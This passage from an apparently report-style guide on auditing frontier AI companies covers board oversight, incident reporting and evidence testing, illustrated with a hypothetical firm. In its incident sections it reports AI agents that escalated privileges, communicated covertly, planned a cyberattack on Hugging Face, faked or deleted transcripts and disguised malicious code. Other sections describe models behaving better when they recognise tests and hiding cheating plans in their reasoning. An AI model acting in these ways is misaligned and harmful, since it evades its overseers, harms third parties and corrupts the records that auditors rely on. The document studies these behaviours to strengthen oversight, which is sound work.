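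Finally, staff need a protected channel for raising concerns that bypasses the people those concerns are about. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's channel, which was among the strongest they found. Staff can anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's safety policy. Anthropic promises them protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. But the officer also helps decide whether releases go ahead, so a complaint about a release will often be partly about the officer. The chief audit executive or the committee chair would be a better first contact. Companies should also state which confidential material staff may share through the channel, since uncertainty could deter the people who know most.

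### Who can act on the report at Anthropic

A reporting line is only useful if someone who receives the reports can act on them. At Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, it is unusually complicated to work out who can act.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the general power to elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. That majority is four of seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors.

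Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to anyone except shareholders. The trust is meant to supply the missing accountability.

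The trust would be slow to remove the chief executive, though, because it can't do so directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to act through the directors it elects, and replace them if they refused. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and, since October, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it.

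Outsiders can do little if the trust fails. Sharma notes that outside shareholders would need to hold 10 percent of a defined class of voting power for at least a year and throughout the lawsuit to enforce the trust agreement in court. That holding would be worth many billions of dollars at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported before the listing. Shareholders keep other legal remedies, and the trustees, the company and the founders' share have separate enforcement rights.

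The board also has a safety and risk committee, which would be the obvious recipient of an audit report on catastrophic risk. KSL names two members, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience from an industry that has to prove its products safe to a regulator. But two people is a small committee for this subject, and neither made a career in AI research.

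The committee's authority over releases is less clear. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Sharma describes it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment and the plans based on it are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to risks other developers already create. In every other case, directors could receive an adverse audit finding but have no decision to approve. The board could fix this by requiring its committee's consent for any release that relies on a control an auditor has found ineffective.

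The board's leadership is also awkward, because its chair, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Because the trust controls the board majority, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some independence rules. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put her on the committee that nominates directors. The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, whose members must be independent. The chief audit executive should therefore send reports directly to the audit committee and the safety and risk committee, and let their chairs put the reports on the board's agenda.

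### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI's commercial company answers to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26 percent of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement OpenAI signed with California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office in October 2025 lets the committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

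This power is stronger than any that Anthropic's public documents seem to give its committee. If an auditor found that the thresholds themselves were too lax at Larch's equivalent of OpenAI, they could take that finding to people with the authority to act on it.

The committee still has to learn of a problem in time to act on it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews each model and recommends safeguards, then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. Stelling and colleagues noted that OpenAI's leaders could also decide without the advisory group taking part. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but it must first know there is something to ask about. A rule requiring the company to tell the committee about every serious disagreement between the advisory group and the chief executive would close much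 of this gap.

The independence of the committee's members is mixed. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Christiano is a foundation director and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer, so he can hear its discussions.

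At Google and Meta, AI is one business among several, so a finding has to pass through more layers of the company to reach the board. Google DeepMind's framework mentions only "appropriate corporate governance bodies", according to Stelling and colleagues, so an outsider can't tell whether a warning would reach the board of its parent company, Alphabet. In 2025, Alphabet agreed to set up a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of a settlement with shareholders who had sued over its antitrust troubles. That committee could take reports on catastrophic risk if its charter included them.

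Meta already has most of a suitable reporting line, built for privacy. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Meta $5 billion over privacy in 2019, it also required the company to create a privacy committee of independent directors, whom Mark Zuckerberg can't remove on his own. An outside assessor, approved by the FTC, reports to that committee every quarter. Meta could copy this arrangement for catastrophic risk. Without similar protection for the directors, an adverse report would go to people who depend on Zuckerberg for their seats, because he controls most of the shareholders' votes.

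### What the published frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median for governance was 20 percent, but a company that adopted its peers' best commitments would have scored 75 percent. The researchers suggest that this gap exists partly because AI companies haven't adopted methods that banks and airlines have used for decades.

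| Commitment | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit of AI risk | Microsoft 50% | Seven companies at 0%, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon |
| External audit | G42 90%, Anthropic 75% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among those at 10% |
| Reports to senior managers and the board | OpenAI and Anthropic 75% | xAI and Cohere 0% |
| Board committee on risk | OpenAI and Naver 90% | Nine companies at 10% or less |
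| Letting outside evaluators report without suppression | None | All 12 at 0% |

Microsoft received its 50 percent for stating that its framework is subject to independent internal audit. The researchers could not tell whether the auditors examine the controls or only check whether staff follow procedure. Anthropic's external reviews were expressly limited to procedure.

The reporting scores overstate how much some companies report to their boards, because the criterion also counts reports to senior managers. OpenAI scored 75 percent largely for reports to the Safety Advisory Group. Amazon scored 50 percent for sending results above its danger threshold to a senior vice president, the chief security officer and lawyers, none of whom receives them as a director.

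The study rates what companies have published, so their practice may be better or worse. The frameworks have also changed. Anthropic, for example, scored 25 percent for board oversight because its policy named no risk committee, and it now has one. The zeros for internal audit are still informative, because a company with a good audit function for catastrophic risk would have little reason to hide it.

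### Through management or straight to the regulator

Under the European code and the laws in California and New York, the developer reports its own incidents. This makes sense as a starting point, because managers have the logs, understand the system and can begin repairs while they write the report. But they decide whether an event is serious enough to report, and they may want to know exactly what happened before they tell a regulator anything.

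Bank auditors have a second reporting line, to the supervisor. The Bank of England closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in July 1991 after its auditors reported massive fraud. British law then allowed a bank's auditors to speak to the supervisor without breaching confidentiality, but did not require them to. An inquiry led by Lord Justice Bingham recommended making this a duty, which Britain did in 1994 and the European Union did in 1995. EU law now requires a bank's auditor to promptly tell the supervisor about any material breach of the law or any threat to the bank's ability to keep operating, and protects auditors who do so in good faith.

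The legal duty doesn't guarantee that auditors and regulators will talk to each other. British bank auditors had this duty before the financial crisis, but regulators had not made a habit of talking to them. In 2011 a House of Lords committee found that the auditors and the supervisor had met remarkably little as the crisis approached, and called this a "dereliction of duty" by both.

Requiring AI assessors to report to the state raises further objections. Engineers may be less open with an assessor who could be required to tell the state what they said. Unlike a bank, which must have an auditor, a developer can stop inviting an assessor. Assessors who fear legal liability might also report everything, which would make it hard for a small office to find the serious cases.

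American securities law offers a compromise that would suit AI better. It gives the company the first chance to report a problem, but the regulator still finds out if the company does nothing. If a listed company's auditor finds a serious illegal act that management won't correct, she reports it to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission and send her proof that it did. If no proof arrives, she must send her report to the Commission herself, whether or not she resigns.

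Larch could put much of this into its assessor's contract now, by naming the authority she may contact and waiving confidentiality when she contacts it. Only legislation could require her to report and protect her from losing the job for doing so. If people are in immediate danger, she should tell the board and the regulator at the same time.

### What a faster line would have changed in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI show which delays a second line could shorten.

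| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11–13 July | June |
| First known discovery | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July | OpenAI discovered it in August |
| OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI gave notice | Public announcement on 21 July | September |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI announced the breach a day after it concluded that its agents were probably responsible, so requiring an auditor to alert the regulator at that point would have saved almost no time. The delay came earlier, in the week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that it was involved. The victim had gone public four days before OpenAI identified the attacker. Directors might have learned sooner under a rule requiring notice within 24 hours of a suspicion, but only if somebody at OpenAI had suspected something.

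The Medicare case, which involved a portal for Australia's public health insurance, had two delays. OpenAI didn't notice the access until August, at least a month after it happened, and notice went out only in September. A second reporting line could have shortened the second delay. If an assessor had learned of the discovery in August and had 72 hours to report it, notice would have gone out in August or the first days of September. Nobody had noticed the access in June or July, so an assessor could have shortened the first delay only by testing the monitoring beforehand and telling the board that it missed this kind of access.

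It is also doubtful that the law clearly required either incident to be reported. California's SB 53 covers a loss of control if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that quietly reads government data and hurts nobody might fit neither description. A board that copies its reporting triggers from the statute would therefore miss some of the best warnings.

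### California's case against OpenAI

The lawsuit that Bonta filed on 16 November 2026 is largely about such warnings, and its allegations go well beyond Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is a count of self-reported losses of control, not of confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also alleges that agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that they gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

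He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026) and says OpenAI failed to give his office detailed information on dozens of the other incidents. In a statement, he blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

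OpenAI denies that it hides its problems. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand misaligned behaviour and has created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. While Bonta's office was still investigating, Pusateri said that OpenAI had notified the affected organisations and was continuing a broader review of what its models had done. OpenAI may well be right that its rivals have the same problem, and a company that counts its incidents will look worse than one that doesn't.

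Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as court orders and repayment of profits. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can, however, count violations in ways that make the total much larger. The orders would matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors its models.

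Directors should take an interest in the figure of 80 whatever the court decides. One escaped agent could be an accident, but dozens would suggest that the test environments shared a weakness, and a board can see that pattern only if it receives every case. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee should be able to tell from its own records when it learned of each incident, who told it and what it asked for in response. A shareholder's lawyer preparing a Caremark claim would start with the same records.

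## Collect the evidence and test the controls

Larch's engineer staged 40 attacks on the misuse monitor herself and found that it missed 14. She could not have learned this from the monitor's design document. The assessor who judges Larch's five claims needs both documents and tests, but Larch will hand over the documents much more readily.

### What each kind of information can support

Homewood and colleagues sort an assessor's sources into four kinds. Structural information covers who is responsible for what, and includes organisation charts, board minutes and published policies. Procedural information covers how staff should do the work, and includes system documentation and evaluation methods. Operational information covers how they actually do it, and includes interviews, incident records and walkthroughs, in which the assessor follows one piece of work from start to finish. Technical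 information comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes logs, raw test results and sometimes the weights.

Gomez and colleagues use the same four kinds to work out what an auditor loses when a company withholds one. Applied to Larch, their analysis looks like this:

| Information | What the assessor would examine | What she can't conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The safety committee's powers and minutes | Who could approve or refuse a release |
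| Procedural | Instructions for testing cyber abilities and handling alerts | That the controls would work if staff followed the instructions |
| Operational | Interviews with on-call staff, incident records, a walkthrough of one alert | That staff followed the instructions |
| Technical | Monitoring logs, raw test results, the models | That the classifier blocks what Larch claims it blocks |

A company risks little by sharing structural information, and an auditor can't plan her work without it. Technical information is the most dangerous to share, because a thief could use the weights or the details of a safeguard, but it is also the best evidence of whether a technical control works. With only structural and procedural information, an assessor could conclude that Larch has a sensible process for handling alerts, but not that anyone responds to them overnight.

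Managers can also sign written statements confirming that they did what they should have done. These are easy to get and carry almost no security risk, but they are more like further claims than evidence.

Interviews have a different weakness, because employees may hold back. Homewood and colleagues list several reasons: employees fear retaliation, stand to gain financially from a release, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. If staff know that the assessor will read their messages, they may move awkward conversations somewhere that leaves no record. The assessor should therefore interview people privately, and ask them to show her how they handled a particular alert instead of describing how they usually do it.

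### What METR could conclude from documents

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains that ordinary tests of such a model would be misleading because a determined attacker can fine-tune it (train it further) to remove its refusals or make it better at causing harm. OpenAI therefore did this fine-tuning itself to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity. It reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which the company's framework requires stronger safeguards.

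METR (2025) reviewed the method before OpenAI ran the final experiments. OpenAI gave METR an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a different model, o4-mini. METR then met the researchers to ask questions. METR could recommend only changes that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that OpenAI could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

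METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent ones, including extra checks on ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA had become important because an earlier model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on OpenAI's other three biology tests.

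The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process, and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Without this information, an outsider can't tell how close the model came to the thresholds, or whether OpenAI would have changed its decision if ProtocolQA had had the opposite result.

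This review shows that experienced outsiders examined the method, asked for six urgent changes, and believe that OpenAI made five of them. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also didn't rerun any of the experiments, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a review of methodology can't catch mistakes in running the tests. The review is still a good example for other assessors because METR stated these limits plainly and kept its conclusion within them.

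### Tests that a control on paper would fail

Under every safety framework, a bad result is supposed to have consequences. Gomez and colleagues suggest asking for a documented case in which the framework stopped or materially changed a decision. Suppose Larch's safety committee considered 18 versions between January and June and approved all of them without changes. Either all 18 were fine or the committee approves everything. To find out which, the assessor can search the minutes for a version that went into use despite an unresolved concern or a dissenting view.

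If no difficult case came up in those six months, she can create one. She could give the committee a mock file with a failed classifier test on page 40 and see whether it refuses approval. Committee members should know that such exercises happen, but not when to expect one.

She should also confirm that the model Larch evaluated is the model it deployed. She can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file that holds the weights, which changes if anyone alters even one weight. The assessor records the hash when Larch runs its safety tests and compares it with the hash of the model that customers are using. She should calculate both herself or watch someone do it, since otherwise she would be relying on Larch's claim that they match.

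A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, because companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. In that case she needs a record of the conversion and new tests of the compressed version. Even if the weights match, the filters, instructions and tools around them may have changed, so she has to compare those too.

Rerunning some of the company's evaluations can catch mistakes that a document review misses. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Outsiders who follow the written procedure sometimes find errors in the original run, a biased scoring method, or a score that changes a lot when someone rewords the question slightly. At Larch, the assessor could repeat every cyber evaluation whose result fell just short of requiring stronger safeguards, plus a few she picks at random so that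 Larch can't predict them all.

Repeat runs won't match exactly, because models don't give the same answer every time. She and Larch should agree beforehand how large a difference counts as a discrepancy. If they wait until they have seen the new score, Larch will be tempted to explain away any gap.

Finally, she should trace incidents from the first alert to the repair, and check that the repair dealt with the cause. Events at OpenAI just before the attack on Hugging Face show why. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's agents had discovered by 26 June how to gain administrator access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They were also leaving one another messages there. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and a security investigation began the next day.

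OpenAI paused several evaluations, worked on the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the old messages. It approved a restart on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents were communicating through Artifactory again, because they could still see one another's activity in it. That night they set up a message board, where they planned the attack on Hugging Face.

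An assessor who looked only at the incident ticket on 7 July might have marked the control as effective, because the ticket showed an investigation, a repair and an approval. To find out whether it was, she would have had to ask what the agents had been doing in Artifactory and whether they could do it again. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask similar questions after serious incidents, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned fix would address that cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

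The assessor should also collect some events from outside Larch's list of incidents, such as customer complaints, warnings from other companies and outages, and check that each appears in Larch's records. If she starts only from Larch's list, she will miss any incident that Larch failed to include. Wijk and colleagues did a similar check when they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched their transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

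### How to give access, and what it costs

All of these tests require access to sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues describe three arrangements that limit the danger of giving that access, and a company can combine them.

Tiered access lets people see only what their roles require. Generalist auditors read policies and governance documents through ordinary company systems, while a few technical specialists can examine red-teaming logs, security incidents or even model weights. The US Federal Reserve restricts confidential information about banks in a similar way. Each specialist is one more person whom a thief could bribe, threaten or hack. Tiers can also split the evidence, so that an auditor who reads a committee's approval never sees the test result that contradicts it. Somebody senior therefore needs access to both, which makes that person the most attractive target.

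A clean room is a secure environment in which assessors can examine material but not take it away. The proposed room would have no outside network connection, and assessors couldn't copy text, plug in a drive or capture the screen. For the most sensitive material, they would have to work in a guarded room at the company's headquarters. These restrictions make bulk theft much harder, but a clean room gathers valuable secrets in one place and can't stop people from remembering what they read. The system also logs everything assessors open, which protects the company but could reveal what they suspect. Someone outside the teams under review should keep that log.

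Time-limited access ends after an agreed period and usually caps how fast the assessor can make requests. Apollo Research worked under such limits when it studied the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The cap slows anyone trying to copy a lot of material, but a careful thief may need only a few items, and the material stays exposed until access ends.

Limits on speed and access can also restrict what an assessor can conclude. OpenAI first allowed Wijk and colleagues to process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on their second visit and 400 million on their third. They found the increases very helpful given the amount of data. They could not question the main model involved in the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, and they had to ask OpenAI for each dataset instead of retrieving it themselves.

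Some material may be too sensitive for any of this. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. A summary protects the material well, but the assessor then depends on the system that wrote it. If she can't examine the evidence or verify the summary, her conclusion should be weaker and she should say why.

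Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that METR gained access to the most capable internal models at all four. This is evidence against the view, which developers' arguments sometimes imply, that outsiders can never safely see their most advanced models. Refusing access also creates a security risk, because a weakness that no outsider looks for may remain unfixed until an attacker finds it.

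### How many cases to check

Larch claims that a trained person reviewed every monitoring flag within an hour. Suppose the monitor raised 4,200 flags between January and June. The assessor can check the one-hour limit for every flag by using a computer to compare the flag and review times. Checking whether the reviewers made the right decisions requires a person to read each session, so she does that for a sample. An escalation failure is a session that a reviewer should have passed to the incident response team but didn't.

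If reviewers fail in a proportion *p* of flagged sessions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen sessions are all free of failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 5 percent and *n* is 59, that chance is 0.95^59, or about 4.8 percent, and it is lower still when *p* is higher. An assessor who finds no failures in 59 randomly chosen sessions can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent.

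She can't say that reviewers never fail. Even after a clean sample, they could have mishandled up to about 200 of the 4,200 sessions.

If she wants to allow for one failure, she has to add the chance of finding exactly one:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

With *p* at 5 percent, the total first drops below 5 percent when *n* reaches 93. One failure in 93 sessions therefore supports the same conclusion as no failures in 59.

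The assessor should choose between these plans before she starts. If she checks 59 sessions, finds one failure, and then checks another 34 in the hope that they are clean, she gives the company a second chance to pass. Under that rule, a review process that fails 5 percent of the time would pass the test about 7.5 percent of the time, so her confidence would be closer to 92 percent than 95.

The larger sample is also fairer to Larch. If its reviewers fail in only 1 percent of sessions, which is well within the limit, they have a 45 percent chance of at least one failure in 59 sessions. With 93 sessions and one failure allowed, their chance of failing the test drops to about 24 percent.

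The arithmetic depends on where the sample comes from. The assessor should draw it from the monitor's own log, since staff may have left awkward sessions out of a list they compiled by hand. The sample should also cover the full six months, because reviewers might do well in an ordinary week and badly over a holiday. If Larch lets her read just 30 sessions and she finds no failures, she can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 10 percent.

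### Why attackers change the arithmetic

The monitor had flagged all 59 sessions in that sample, so the sample provides no evidence about attacks the monitor missed, and the engineer had to stage some attacks herself. If the monitor caught 90 percent of attacks like hers, as Larch claims, and each attack were an independent trial, a test of 40 attacks would produce 14 or more misses only about once in 50,000 tests. Her team leader can reasonably ask whether the attacks were realistic, but bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the result.

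They probably weren't independent, however, because most of the 14 attacks that got through used several accounts at once. The monitor seems to be particularly weak against such attacks, which is more worrying than an average detection rate of 65 percent would suggest. An attacker who discovers this weakness will use several accounts every time instead of trying every method equally often.

Random sampling works for routine operation but not against an attacker. A random sample of past sessions gives a fair idea of how often tired reviewers will make mistakes next month, but an attacker looks for the cases in which the control fails. Suppose a safeguard fails only in an unusual kind of session that makes up 0.5 percent of traffic. A random sample of 59 sessions has a 74 percent chance of including none of that kind. The assessor would probably report a clean result, even though an attacker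 who knew how to create such a session could get through on every attempt.

To test a control against attackers, the assessor needs people who try to break it. The Frontier Model Forum says that testers should resemble the likely attackers. For a widely available product such as Larch's chat service, they should include unskilled users who keep trying. For the version that Larch gives to selected security firms, they should imitate skilled attackers who will put in serious effort. The result depends heavily on the testers' skill and time, so the assessor shouldn't turn it into a failure rate. A statement such as "Four specialists worked for three weeks and found two ways past the classifier" is more honest, and a board can understand it.

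### When the model may distort the evidence

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, which would undermine the audit. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Developers have reported the problem in their own models. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that the model recognised many test scenarios as tests and generally behaved unusually well after doing so. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, misbehaviour increased in some cases. The same month, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that training had cut the rate at which o3 secretly broke rules from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But they also found that models broke fewer rules when they believed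 they were being tested, so they couldn't rule out that this belief explained part of the improvement.

By February 2026, the problem of models recognising tests had become serious enough to stop an assessment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in brief early tests, but that the model very often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Other assessors should also be willing to say when a test was uninformative, since a board could easily mistake a long list of passed tests for proof of safety.

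An assessor can reduce the problem by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with a random sample of its real work inside the company. She can also build tests from real tasks and report how often the model mentioned being tested. None of this is conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Models can also tamper with the records an assessor reads. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had read a paper about the benchmark they were working on, and believed that an automated scorer would inspect their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up that check, but the belief led the agents to research ways of faking or deleting their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined contained some faked commands. All the examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out that agents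 had altered other records without leaving a trace.

A transcript is therefore weaker evidence when the model under investigation could have changed it. At Larch, the assessor should compare Larch 4's transcripts with records from machines Larch 4 can't control, such as the logs of the servers it contacted. She doesn't have to check every line. Wijk and colleagues had no times for individual actions, so they estimated them and tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

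Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators often learn a great deal from it. In the Hugging Face case, agents discussed in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. But the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time. In another 2025 study, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and it learned to hide the plans and kept cheating.

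A model's reasoning is strong evidence of a problem if it reveals a plan to deceive, but innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that there is no problem. An assessor should ask to see the original reasoning rather than a summary, and ask whether the company ever trained the model to make its reasoning look better, because such training would make the reasoning much less useful as evidence.

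### Using AI agents to read the records

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts, and these agents often directed many other agents. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself more than the three investigators could properly check.

Some of the errors were basic. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

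Other errors were harder to detect. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The agent that analysed the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first analysis might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The investigators saw no sign that either agent was lying. But GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and they weren't confident they would have caught it lying.

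Larch's assessor will probably need AI agents as well, and she can check them in several ways:

- She compares totals. If Larch has 4,200 flagged sessions and the agents' results cover 3,900, she finds out what happened to the other 300.
- She requires a pointer to the original record for every finding, and opens the record herself before she relies on it.
- She mixes in sessions whose contents she already knows, including some with serious misuse, and counts how many the agents find.
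- She reads a random sample of the sessions that the agents dismissed as harmless.
- She gives part of the work to another developer's model, which is less likely to make the same mistakes.

The sampling formula applies to the dismissed sessions too. If the agents clear 4,000 sessions and she finds nothing serious in a sample of 59, she can be 95 percent confident that they wrongly cleared fewer than 200. That may be good enough for clumsy attempts at fraud, but it is a poor result when one missed session could be the start of a major cyberattack. She would do better to spend most of her own reading time on the sessions where a mistake would be worst, such as those involving Larch 4 or an engineer's login.

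## Combine separate findings into one company-wide report

By the end of September, Larch's directors might have an outside assessor's tests, internal audit's reviews and the safety team's own results on the five controls against cyber misuse. Most of the findings are favourable, and all of them may be correct, but the directors can't conclude from them that Larch is well protected, because nobody has examined how the findings fit together.

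### What separate findings can miss

Larch claims that a trained person reviewed every monitoring flag within an hour, and that staff cut off the attacker's access within four hours in every confirmed case. Both claims could be true even if an attacker kept access for days after a flag, because the four hours start only when somebody confirms the case. A reviewer who finds a session suspicious might spend three days consulting colleagues before confirming it. If an assessor reports only that both claims are true, a director could easily and mistakenly infer that attackers lose access within about five hours of a flag.

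Findings can also use different units. Larch claims that its classifier blocks 99 percent of prohibited requests and that its monitor flags 90 percent of serious attempts. Multiplying the two miss rates wrongly suggests that one attack in a thousand gets past both, because one attempt may involve a hundred requests. If each request has an independent 1 percent chance of getting past the classifier, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

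These mistakes resemble the abstraction error, except that here assessors have examined every part and missed only the connections. The most direct remedy is to stage one attack, from the false account to the final cut-off, and time each step, which would make the three-day delay obvious.

### An assurance map for Larch

Auditors use the term "combined assurance" when a company plans the work of all its assessors together and reads their findings together. Their usual tool is an assurance map, a table with risks in the rows and controls in the columns. Each cell records who assessed the control against that risk, and when. The person who keeps the map marks gaps (nobody has assessed the control), overlaps (two assessors did the same work), and stale entries (something important has changed since the test).

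Larch's map at the end of September might look like this:

| Route to a major cyberattack | Capability evaluation | Output classifier | Misuse monitoring | Incident response | Deployment decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False account, Larch 3 | Outside assessor, March (stale) | Outside assessor and internal audit's specialists, June (overlap) | Larch's own engineer, June (not independent) | Internal audit, September | Internal audit, July |
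| Security firm's stolen login, Larch 3 with looser filters | Outside assessor, March (stale) | Gap | Gap | Internal audit, September | Internal audit, July |
| Engineer's stolen login, Larch 4 | Outside assessor, August | No such control | Gap | Gap | Internal audit, July |

Larch released a retrained version of Larch 3 in May, so the March tests covered a model that customers no longer use. Only seven of the 14 combinations where Larch has a control have a current finding from someone independent of the team that runs the control. The bottom row is the most worrying, because Larch 4 is the more capable model and no independent assessor has tested the only two controls that could stop an attack in progress.

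The overlap may be wasteful. Repeating a test is valuable if the second team uses different methods, but at Larch both teams attacked the ordinary classifier and nobody tested the looser filters. The map also needs a row for theft of the model weights, which Larch can't fill in until it writes claims about its server security.

Entries on a map aren't all equally reliable. American financial auditors face this problem when they want to use tests done by a company's own staff. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a listed company's controls over financial reporting, requires an auditor to judge the competence and objectivity of whoever did the work. She shouldn't use work by someone who is very weak in either respect, however strong in the other. The riskier the control, the more of the testing she has to do herself.

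Larch's engineer is competent, but she works for the team that runs the monitor, so a pass would have been weak evidence that it works. The monitor failed her test, though, and she had no obvious reason to make her own team look bad. The directors should therefore take the result seriously until someone independent repeats the test.

A map that staff update once a quarter will often be wrong. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews after major releases and serious incidents, in addition to scheduled reviews. Larch could connect the map to its release system, which would automatically mark the affected entries as stale when a new model version is released. The chief audit executive should decide when to remove the mark, since managers would be tempted to call every change minor.

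Even a full and current map shows only where people looked. If Larch coloured each completed cell green, the monitoring cell in the top row would be green despite the 14 missed attacks, so each cell should link to its finding.

### How confidence combines across claims

Suppose the assessor later fills the gaps and concludes that all five of Larch's claims hold, with a 95 percent chance of being right about each. Her chance of being right about all five depends on how her possible errors are related.

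- If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent.
- If no two errors ever occur together, the five 5 percent chances add up to 25 percent, which leaves 75 percent.
- If the errors always occur together, for example because a corrupted log would spoil every test, the chance is 95 percent.

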